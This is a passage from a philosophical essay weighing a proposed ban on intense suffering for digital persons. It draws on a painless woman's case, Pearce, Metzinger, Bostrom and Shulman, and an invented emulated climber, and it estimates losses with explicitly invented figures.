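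Cameron's life is evidence about how a person fares with very little suffering, but not about whether Pearce's replacement for pain would work. She notices a burn when she smells it or somebody tells her, not because her mood drops from delight to contentment.

The closest thing to a test of painless warnings went badly. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people whose hands were numb from leprosy, tried to build them an artificial sense of pain. His team fitted sensors that set off a sound or a light when a patient pressed too hard. Patients ignored the signals when they wanted to finish what they were doing. Brand then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients turned the system off before doing anything risky.

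An abolitionist can say that Brand never tried the right kind of signal, because he used lights and sounds rather than a loss of pleasure. A steep fall from +95 to +73 might be impossible to ignore, or it might be as easy to put up with as a slightly dull evening. In the formula, a gap of 12 counts the same anywhere on the scale. But pain may command attention partly because it is below neutral, and nobody has found out whether an equal drop that stays above neutral would do the same.

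(Pearce has biological minds in view. He told Raal that he doesn't believe a digital computer could ever be a unified conscious mind, so he presumably thinks that there will never be any digital persons to protect.)

### Does happiness need a contrast?

Some people think a life without suffering would be flat even if it were safe. The psychologist Brock Bastian argues that we need suffering to experience its opposite, including pleasure, satisfaction and meaning. On this view, Cameron should find it hard to be happy, because she has so little suffering to compare her happiness with.

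Pearce replies that the argument would work just as well in reverse. Some people have been in pain or depressed for as long as they can remember, and it would be offensive to tell them they aren't really suffering because they have never been happy. If they can suffer without happiness as a contrast, it isn't clear why anyone would need to suffer in order to be happy.

The contrast argument is more plausible as a claim about psychology. Food tastes better after a fast, and a tent is more welcome after a day in a blizzard. Siri Leknes and other neuroscientists found that volunteers could experience moderately painful heat as pleasant when the alternative was severe pain, although the same heat was unpleasant when the alternative was only warm.

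This result is awkward for Pearce as well as useful to Bastian. If how something feels depends on what people compare it with, someone used to +100 might find +70 dreadful. Take the extreme case, in which a day feels good only by being better than a person's average day. Three days at 70, 80 and 90 have an average of 80, so they would feel like −10, 0 and +10, and

(−10) + 0 + 10 = 0.

Every life would then be exactly neutral on average, and gradients of bliss would achieve nothing. Chronic depression would also be impossible, since a depressed person's average would soon sink to match their mood. But both chronic depression and lasting cheerfulness like Cameron's exist, so comparison must be only part of what makes an experience feel good or bad.

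Even if happiness needs some contrast, a person can get it without falling below neutral, by comparing a good day with a better one. Cameron's feelings do vary. The New York Times' *How Pain Tolerance and Anxiety Seem to Be Connected* (2019) reports that she has felt sad when someone close to her died, and Alexander says that she cries at sad films. Some of her sadness may have been below neutral, but she seems to have lived without the worst feelings, which are all that the suffering ban would remove.

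Cameron has probably missed some pleasures that depend on suffering. She says she has never felt the "adrenaline rush" other people talk about, and someone who is never in pain can't enjoy the relief when it stops. Relief is a real pleasure, and climbers and people breaking a fast are right to value it, but few people would burn a hand just to feel the pain stop.

### Work, marriage and other people's pain

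Bastian's claim is about meaning as well as pleasure, and the published case report doesn't record how meaningful Cameron finds her life. From the outside, her life seems to contain most of what people usually mention when asked what makes life meaningful. She has married twice and gets on very well with her two children. She taught in a primary school for years, then retrained to work with people who had severe mental disabilities. She has strong political opinions and goes to protests.

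Cameron's patience is relevant to Brady's argument that people need suffering to develop a good character. The people she worked with could be erratic and aggressive, and she says this never riled her. Brady might answer that this is luck rather than virtue, because she had no anger to control. A frightened pupil would probably not care about the difference. Courage is a harder case, since it is doubtful that someone who is never afraid can be brave.

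Cameron's first husband had bipolar disorder and killed himself. She went back to work the day after the funeral. She told an interviewer that this "sounds cold", but that when you can no longer help one person you have to help everyone else. Some readers will admire this and others will find it chilling. She at least wasn't indifferent to other people, since she had tried to help her husband and went on looking after others.

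Her condition does seem to have limited her understanding of other people's pain. She used to tell pregnant women, "Don't worry, it's not as bad as people say it is." She meant it kindly, but for most of them it was false. For more than forty years she had heard other women describe labour and assumed they were exaggerating. Testimony is supposed to help people understand suffering they haven't been through, but it didn't help her until a doctor told her that she was unusual. She was still good at caring for people in difficulty, so perhaps carers need to recognise that someone is in pain more than they need to know how it feels.

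### One woman among people who suffer

Cameron is only one person, and doctors noticed her because she was doing so well after surgery. Someone with the same genes who had died in a childhood accident would never have met Srivastava. Nor can anyone tell which of her qualities come from her genes. She might have been just as kind with an ordinary sense of pain, and her forgetfulness may or may not be part of the same condition. (Mice without FAAH have trouble with short-term memory and also get over learned fears more easily, so it is possible that she is calm partly because her fears don't last.)

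Cameron also depends on people who feel pain. They notice her injuries, and they built the hospitals that treat her. Their fears presumably helped make the roads and kitchens around her safer. A society of people like her would have to find some other way of noticing danger, and we can't tell from her case how well it would manage.

In one respect Cameron is a harder test than the ban requires, because digital persons under the ban could still have headaches, stage fright and a good deal of sorrow, most of which she has lived without. But she was born this way rather than made so against her wishes. She has never had a strong grief that she wanted to keep or a fear that she was proud of mastering. Someone who had known both and then lost the capacity for them by law might miss them in a way that Cameron can't.

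## A digital person under the ban: what is lost and what can be kept

An emulated human brain would remember fear and grief, so the first digital persons might well miss what they could no longer feel under the ban. Some might want to keep choosing ordeals. People who have proposed protections for digital minds have said little about this, because they mostly worry about suffering that nobody chose.

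### Proposals to restrict digital suffering

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Conscious machines could one day outnumber human beings, and nobody has a theory good enough to tell whether or how much they would suffer. Metzinger would let the ban end early or continue beyond 2050, depending on what researchers find out. The ban would deprive no digital person of a chosen ordeal, because no digital persons would exist while it lasted.

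He worries about any experience that a conscious being would choose to escape if it could. A digital climber who carries on when she could stop at any time is choosing not to escape the climb. But she might still prefer to climb without the misery, so it isn't clear whether the definition covers her. Other people want to discourage the creation of digital minds without forbidding it. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 blog post, suggests taxes, licences and compulsory evaluations.

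The philosophers Saad and Bradley would allow some digital minds and monitor them. Their plan, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent, starts from a thought experiment. Someone is looking at a red apple while scientists replace her neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do the same job. If her experience turned from red to green at some point, the scientists could make the apple keep changing colour for her by switching back and forth across that point. She would never notice, because everything that controls her thoughts and reports would be working as before. Saad and Bradley find this very hard to believe. They conclude that if such small replacements could turn a human brain into a particular digital mind, that mind feels roughly what the human would feel. Its makers could therefore tell from how it functions which states involve suffering, and keep it out of them.

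Saad and Bradley leave room for chosen suffering. They target only suffering that is bad on the whole, because some suffering may be part of gaining knowledge or virtue. They also suggest that a marathon runner's pain may not count as suffering if the runner endorses it. They leave the question of digital persons' autonomy to later work.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should make a mind that will probably live in misery, even if it would be glad to exist. Otherwise a company could design minds to agree to misery, which Bostrom and Shulman call engineered consent. They add that one unusually compliant person could make so many copies of itself that the copies formed an exploited underclass, even though every copy had consented.

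They also think that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. A digital actor who is doing well could still play a bereaved mother, as human actors do. But the actor must not play her by creating a character inside its own mind who really grieves.

Bostrom and Shulman's closest principle to the suffering ban is that designers should keep digital minds from spending "any time far below the zero point", where zero divides good experiences from bad ones. They address this advice to the people who design minds and their surroundings, and don't discuss whether it should overrule an adult who wants a hard night on a mountain. They are mainly concerned with what developers, employers and audiences might do to digital minds. The suffering ban would also stop a digital person from making herself suffer.

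Legislators have a reason to look at chosen ordeals too, because consent can be engineered. If a company built a mind to crave agony and sold tickets to watch it suffer, the mind's enthusiasm would be poor evidence that the agony was good for it. But this is only a reason to ask where a wish came from, and an emulated person may have had hers for decades before anyone could tamper with it.

### Forty days on a simulated mountain

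Ruth, an invented example, climbed mountains for thirty years as a human being and now lives as an emulation. She wants to spend forty days on a simulated mountain that nobody has climbed. Near the top there will be a storm, and for about six hours cold and exhaustion will make her suffer intensely. She runs at ordinary human speed, nobody is pressing her to go, and she has a command that ends the climb at once. She expects to want the suffering to stop and not to use the command. Forty days are 960 hours, so the intense suffering would take up

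6 ÷ 960 ≈ 0.6%

of the climb.

Under the ban she could choose a capped or a suffering-free version of the climb. The capped version is the same as the original until the storm, when software holds her distress just below the legal limit, though her fingers still go numb and her muscles still fail. In the suffering-free version she never minds anything, and the designers have made the route harder so that it takes as much effort as the original.

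| | Original climb | Capped climb | Suffering-free climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | All of it | All except keeping a clear head in agony | More technical skill, no practice at coping with misery |
| Effort (invented units) | 80 climbing, 20 enduring | 80 climbing, 15 enduring | 100 climbing |
| Real stakes | Whatever she agrees to lose | The same | The same |
| Proof of commitment | Time, risk and agony | Time, risk and milder misery | Time and risk |
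| Self-knowledge | How she behaves in agony | How she behaves up to the limit | How she behaves when a task is hard |
| Continuity with her earlier life | Strongest | Strong | Weakest |

Bradford's theory traces the value of achievements to their difficulty, so on that theory the suffering-free climb is as great an achievement as the original. Ruth might reply that she wanted to endure a storm, and this climb has overhangs instead. The capped climb removes 5 of the 100 units of effort. She could make those up on a slightly harder route, but that would also be a different kind of effort.

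The stakes of Ruth's climb don't depend on how she feels. A fall would erase a day's memories if she can restore a backup from the night before, and kill her if she has given up her backups. The suffering ban allows both risks, so she could legally risk death to reach the summit but could not legally have a terrible night on the way. A legislator who lets her risk her life out of respect for her choices needs a reason to forbid her from choosing the terrible night. Vinding's view that some suffering is too bad for any good to outweigh might supply one, but he means suffering that the person cannot consent to, and Ruth consents throughout.

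Forty days of hard work is demanding enough to make the expedition a credible signal to other climbers. Proving something to herself is harder. On a real mountain, turning back can be nearly as gruelling as going on, but Ruth can be warm and comfortable in a second. If she goes on anyway, she has better evidence of her determination than she ever had as a human. The cap would limit that evidence. She couldn't get around the limit by sending a copy of herself into the storm, because the copy would suffer. An unconscious program might predict what she would do, but most climbers want to make the climb, not just learn that they could.

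She may care about knowing how she would behave in agony even though this knowledge has no practical value under a permanent ban, since she will never be in agony again. People similarly wonder whether they would have been brave in a war that ended before they were born.

Continuity matters to Ruth because she once sat out a storm on a ledge with a friend, and she thinks that night showed who she is. She would still have that night in her past under the ban. Human climbers also give up big mountains as they get older without becoming someone else, though age stops them rather than a law. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a procedure that might help: earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. A copy of Ruth saved before the ban could judge whether Ruth under the ban was still the person she had wanted to remain. This loss would mostly fall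 on emulations, because a mind that began on a computer would have no human past to lose touch with.

### If the suffering-free climb cannot be built

There are reasons to doubt that anyone could build the suffering-free climb assumed here. Part of being exhausted is wanting to stop, so a climber who never minded exhaustion might not be enduring anything. The designers can make the climbing harder to replace the lost effort, but that doesn't show they can remove her suffering without changing the rest of her mind.

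Metzinger's account of suffering shows how much they might have to change. He thinks a being can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have states with negative value that become part of this model. It must also be unable to experience those states as mere representations, so that they seem real. Removing any one of the four would prevent suffering. An engineer who wanted a conscious climber who still disliked the cold might remove the fourth condition. Metzinger predicts that the dislike would still occur, but the climber would no longer experience it as part of herself. If the change went far enough, the climber would lose her sense of being a self, so Ruth would be unlikely to accept it as a way of getting to know herself.

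Engineers might instead shift all her feelings upwards, as in Pearce's gradients of bliss, but this could make it harder to find out how she felt. Saad and Bradley's argument applies only to minds that work like a human brain, so we couldn't use it to infer what a mind experiences after engineers cut out whatever produces pain. A climber who reported feeling fine might just have lost the ability to report distress.

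If nobody can build the suffering-free climb, Ruth has to choose between the capped climb and none. The cap might not work either, because holding down her distress could also dull the judgement she needs in a storm. The operators would then have to calm the weather or end the climb before the six hours began. Suppose the whole climb is worth 100 to her, and 10 of that depends on the intense suffering. With a working cap, she loses 10. If the operators end the climb early and she thinks an unfinished one is worthless, she loses all 100, although more than 99% of what she wanted to do was legal. For someone like the widow who refuses the grief pill, there is no storm to calm, so without a working cap, a ban could be enforced only by a much cruder change to her mind.

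### Ordeals for minds that can edit themselves

A digital person might be able to gain the skills of a great climber within hours. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a "solved world" in which technology has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose and human nature can be changed at will. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that even self-improvement becomes redundant there, because tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and brain editing could teach them things without study.

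Ordeals would lose many of their uses in such a world. Nobody would need to fast to acquire self-control or go through a hard winter to become patient. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom answers the general problem by saying that people can create purposes for themselves by adopting goals that limit the means of reaching them, much as Suits said game players do. Ruth's goal could include climbing with the abilities she had as a human.

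This preserves the climb, but it doesn't obviously give a reason to preserve the suffering. If people can choose the rules, they can make a climb hard without making it agonising. Of the huge number of rules they could choose, the ban excludes only the one requiring the climber to feel the full force of the storm.

Bostrom also thinks that some purposes would be less arbitrary because they come from other people. If Ruth cares about a friend who wants her to do something herself, she can't hand the job to a machine. Similarly, robots can't keep up a religious ritual on behalf of believers. These purposes are harder to swap for painless ones. If Ruth promised her partner from the ledge that she would climb one more mountain the old way, only climbing it that way would keep the promise. Her partner could release her from it, but a religious tradition may have nobody with the authority to release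 its followers.

Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* calls some of this a little gimmicky. He imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to rescue. Under the suffering ban, the first person could be only moderately sad. He also doubts that sport would survive when people can edit their bodies. If scientists could predict exactly how much someone would lift from their genes and training, a weightlifting contest would hold few surprises. If everyone had robot bodies, the richest competitor would win.

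Endurance has the same problem. If Ruth can adjust her tolerance for cold, bearing it for six hours may show only what setting she chose. She would have to lock the setting before she started and let other climbers check it. Her achievement would then include refusing an easy way out, as it does for human climbers who refuse bottled oxygen. But she would also have to explain why she chose a setting that hurt so much. Matching how cold felt when she was human is a good reason for her, but it would make no sense for a mind that had never been human.

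Editing memories causes more trouble. Ruth could skip the climb and give herself a memory of it, including the storm. She would feel proud and have a good story, but she wouldn't know how she behaves in agony, because she would never have been in any. If she did the climb and then deleted the worst six hours, she would have suffered just as much and lost what she learned from it. If she forgot beforehand that she had chosen the climb, she would be frightened in the storm and wouldn't know that she could leave. Alexander considers something like this when he imagines people living as Napoleon with only the vaguest memory of their past existence, or none. A person in that position can't affirm the ordeal while it is happening, so it would lack the consent that protects Ruth's climb from the suffering-focused objection. A ban on ordeals that people enter without knowing it would be much easier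 to defend than a ban on Ruth's climb.

Alexander likes Bostrom's passing mention of zones where utopia is suspended and nobody rescues a climber who falls into a crevasse. He asks what should happen if the dying climber regrets the choice and calls for help, and whether zones without a safe word should be legal. For suffering, at least, a safe word seems to take away little of an ordeal's value, because Ruth's command ends the climb along with the pain, so she still has something to lose by using it.

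### Whether a good life needs pain

In his 2009 essay *Serious Stories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, considers the argument that a world without pain would have no stories worth reading, and that we wouldn't want to live in a world we wouldn't want to read about. Books on writing teach that stories need pain, and stories in which everything goes right are unbearable to read.

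He sees the flaw in it, which is that a good story and a good life have to meet different standards. Few people feel that their lives are emptier without the dangers that make a story exciting. He also suggests that stories may need only striving, without pain, and that someone could test this. Ruth's climb without suffering would make a reasonable plot, because readers could wonder throughout the forty days whether she would find a way up, although they would probably wish the storm were still in it.

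Another of his explanations is that happiness isn't intense enough to hold a reader's attention. As human beings are now, a torturer can easily cause suffering more intense than any pleasure an artist or lover can give. People who want intensity may therefore turn to pain. If that explains some chosen ordeals, digital persons might lose interest in those ordeals once they had access to equally intense pleasures. It doesn't explain Ruth's, since she has no special liking for strong sensations and wants to get up the mountain.

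Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right that technology could abolish suffering, but he is drawn to an alternative he calls the path of courage. People would make themselves stronger and get rid of pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, so there would be "no broken people". They would keep other pain, such as that of broken legs and broken hearts.

Yudkowsky's line is close to a suffering ban with a very high threshold, but it depends on what pain does to a person, while the ban's depends on how bad the pain feels. Ruth's six hours might feel worse than anything in a year of drudgery and still leave her intact. The drudgery might wear someone else down without ever reaching the legal limit. If people value their ordeals partly because they came through them whole, Yudkowsky's line would protect more of what they value. But it would be harder to apply, because a legislator can't tell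 in advance who will break.

Yudkowsky ends by saying he doesn't know which path is better. He wonders whether children who grew up with less pain would want to abolish heartbreak next, and then whatever came after it. The same could happen under the ban if people who had never felt anything above the limit came to think it was too high. Their demand for a lower limit might be moral progress, or they might not know what they were giving up.

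### Estimating the loss

Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests that rich experiences could make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. A legislator considering the ban has a similar problem. A rough estimate of the yearly loss is

expected loss = *N* × *p* × *v*,

where *N* is the number of ordeals that the ban prevents, *p* is the chance that the suffering itself is essential to their value, and *v* is the value lost in each if it is. The removal test is a way of estimating *p*. If a substitute would keep most of the value, *v* should be only what the substitute lacks.

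The numbers in the table below are invented, and one unit is the value of an ordinary good day. The last column assumes that each ordeal contains intense suffering as bad as 3 units are good. The ban prevents that suffering whether or not it is essential.

| Kind of ordeal | *N* per year | *p* | *v* | Expected loss | Suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs and other feats of endurance | 5,000 | 0.1 | 20 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
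| Religious ordeals | 2,000 | 0.3 | 50 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Grief that people refuse to have reduced | 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Suffering for art | 1,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 108,000 | | | 241,000 | 324,000 |

With these numbers, the ban does slightly more good than harm. If the chance that grief must hurt this badly were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the expected loss would rise to 441,000 and the ban would do more harm than good. The calculation supports an exemption for religious ordeals because their believers stand to lose so much. Someone who agrees with Vinding about the worst suffering would reject the low figure of 3 units in the last column.

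Grief makes up more than four-fifths of the expected loss because it is so common. Mountaineers and mystics may add much less to the total, though they make better examples than most mourners. The threshold also matters a great deal because grief is so common. If legislators raised it so that nine-tenths of these griefs became legal, the expected loss would fall by 180,000, or about three-quarters.

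The estimate is easy to misread, because *p* is mostly uncertainty about a philosophical question. A *p* of 0.1 for climbs doesn't mean that suffering is essential to one climb in ten. It is more likely to be essential to most of them or to hardly any. The true yearly loss from barred climbs is then probably either close to zero or close to

5,000 × 20 = 100,000,

and the expected loss of 10,000 is an average that may never occur. This makes it valuable to be able to change the law after learning more.

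### The cost of a permanent mistake

Later governments can usually repeal laws that were meant to be permanent, but this may not be true in digital societies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that advanced AI could enforce constitutions and treaties indefinitely, for example by making exact copies of minds committed to enforcing them. They advise against making too many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. The suffering ban might remove that will, since people who have never felt intense grief may not see why anyone would want it back.

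The invented figures for climbs show what permanence costs. If the suffering is essential, each barred climb loses 20 units and saves 3, so the ban does 85,000 units of net harm a year. If it isn't essential, the ban does 15,000 units of good a year. Over 1,000 years, a permanent ban has an expected value, in millions of units, of

0.1 × (−85) + 0.9 × 15 = 5.

Now suppose that legislators review the ban after 20 years, discover the truth, and repeal it if the suffering was essential. The harm in that case is only 1.7 million, and the expected value becomes

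0.1 × (−1.7) + 0.9 × 15 = 13.33.

So even when a ban is a good bet, making it permanent can lose more than half of its value. In this example, it hardly matters which rule comes first as long as legislators can change it. If they allowed the climbs for 20 years and then decided, the expected value would be about 13.2 million, almost the same as if they started with a ban.

The calculation assumes that the review gets the right answer. That would be difficult if everyone had forgotten what the ban prevented, but human beings would still climb, fast and mourn without a limit, and digital persons could compare their lives with human ones. Saved copies from before the ban could also give evidence, though they might be as biased towards life before the ban as the new generation was against it.

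Permitting intense suffering also does harm that can't be undone. Metzinger's main argument for his moratorium is that an explosion of artificial suffering could be dramatic and irrevocable, and nobody should risk that without very good reasons. If Ruth turns out to have been wrong about her six hours, a later law can spare other climbers, but neither the law nor deleting her memory can undo what she went through. Repealing a mistaken ban couldn't give people back the climbs they missed either, but a missed climb is usually a much smaller misfortune than agony that served no purpose.

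Accidents could be far worse for a digital person than for a human. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If Ruth ran a million times faster than a human brain and her stop command failed for one hour, she would experience a million hours of the storm, or about 114 years. A few disasters like that could outweigh thousands of worthwhile climbs, and the estimate above leaves them out.

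This is a good reason to start with a restrictive rule, but not to make it permanent. Legislators could ban intense suffering in general and allow a small number of volunteers to try ordeals at human speed, without being copied, and with a stop command that outsiders can also use. The volunteers could report during the suffering as well as afterwards, so legislators would not have to rely on rosy memories like those of climbers. If most volunteers used the stop command, or found that a capped climb was just as good, the case for keeping the ban would be much stronger.

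### The separate loss of freedom

All this counts only the value of what people would do with their freedom. Suppose the volunteers showed that intense suffering added nothing to any climb. The expected loss from barred climbs would fall to zero, but the ban would still stop Ruth from doing something she wanted to do that harmed nobody else. Adults have the right to make some bad choices, and a law that takes this right away needs a better justification than that the choices are bad.

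To avoid counting the same harm twice, a legislator should include Ruth's disappointment in the estimate of lost value, because it is something she feels, and treat her loss of freedom separately, because it remains even if she isn't disappointed. A mind designed to have no wish for hardship would never complain about the ban, but it would be no freer than Ruth. If there were ten million digital persons, all of them would lose the option of an ordeal, including those who would never have chosen one, though it seems much worse to stop someone who is about to begin.

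Enforcement would also take away some freedom. Officials can see a human climber on a ridge, but they would have to inspect a digital person's feelings to find out whether she is suffering too much. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor private computers anyway, since people could use them to secretly imprison or torture digital minds. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, which would report any crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. That would protect privacy fairly well, but checking whether a widow is grieving within the limit would still be harder to justify than searching for torture victims.

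The ban would also protect some people's freedom by shielding them from pressure to undergo ordeals such as hazing. But a right to refuse, with penalties for anyone who punished a refusal, would help them without stopping Ruth from choosing hardship. It would work less well where the pressure was subtle or where someone had engineered the consent.

Ruth could also complain of unequal treatment. Her friend from the ledge is still human and may legally spend another night there. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, so a legislator could point to relevant differences. Digital persons can run much faster than humans and make copies of themselves, and a company can design their wishes. These are good reasons to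 restrict speed, copying and tampering with consent, but they don't apply to Ruth, who is one woman climbing at human speed and wanted to do this long before she was digital.
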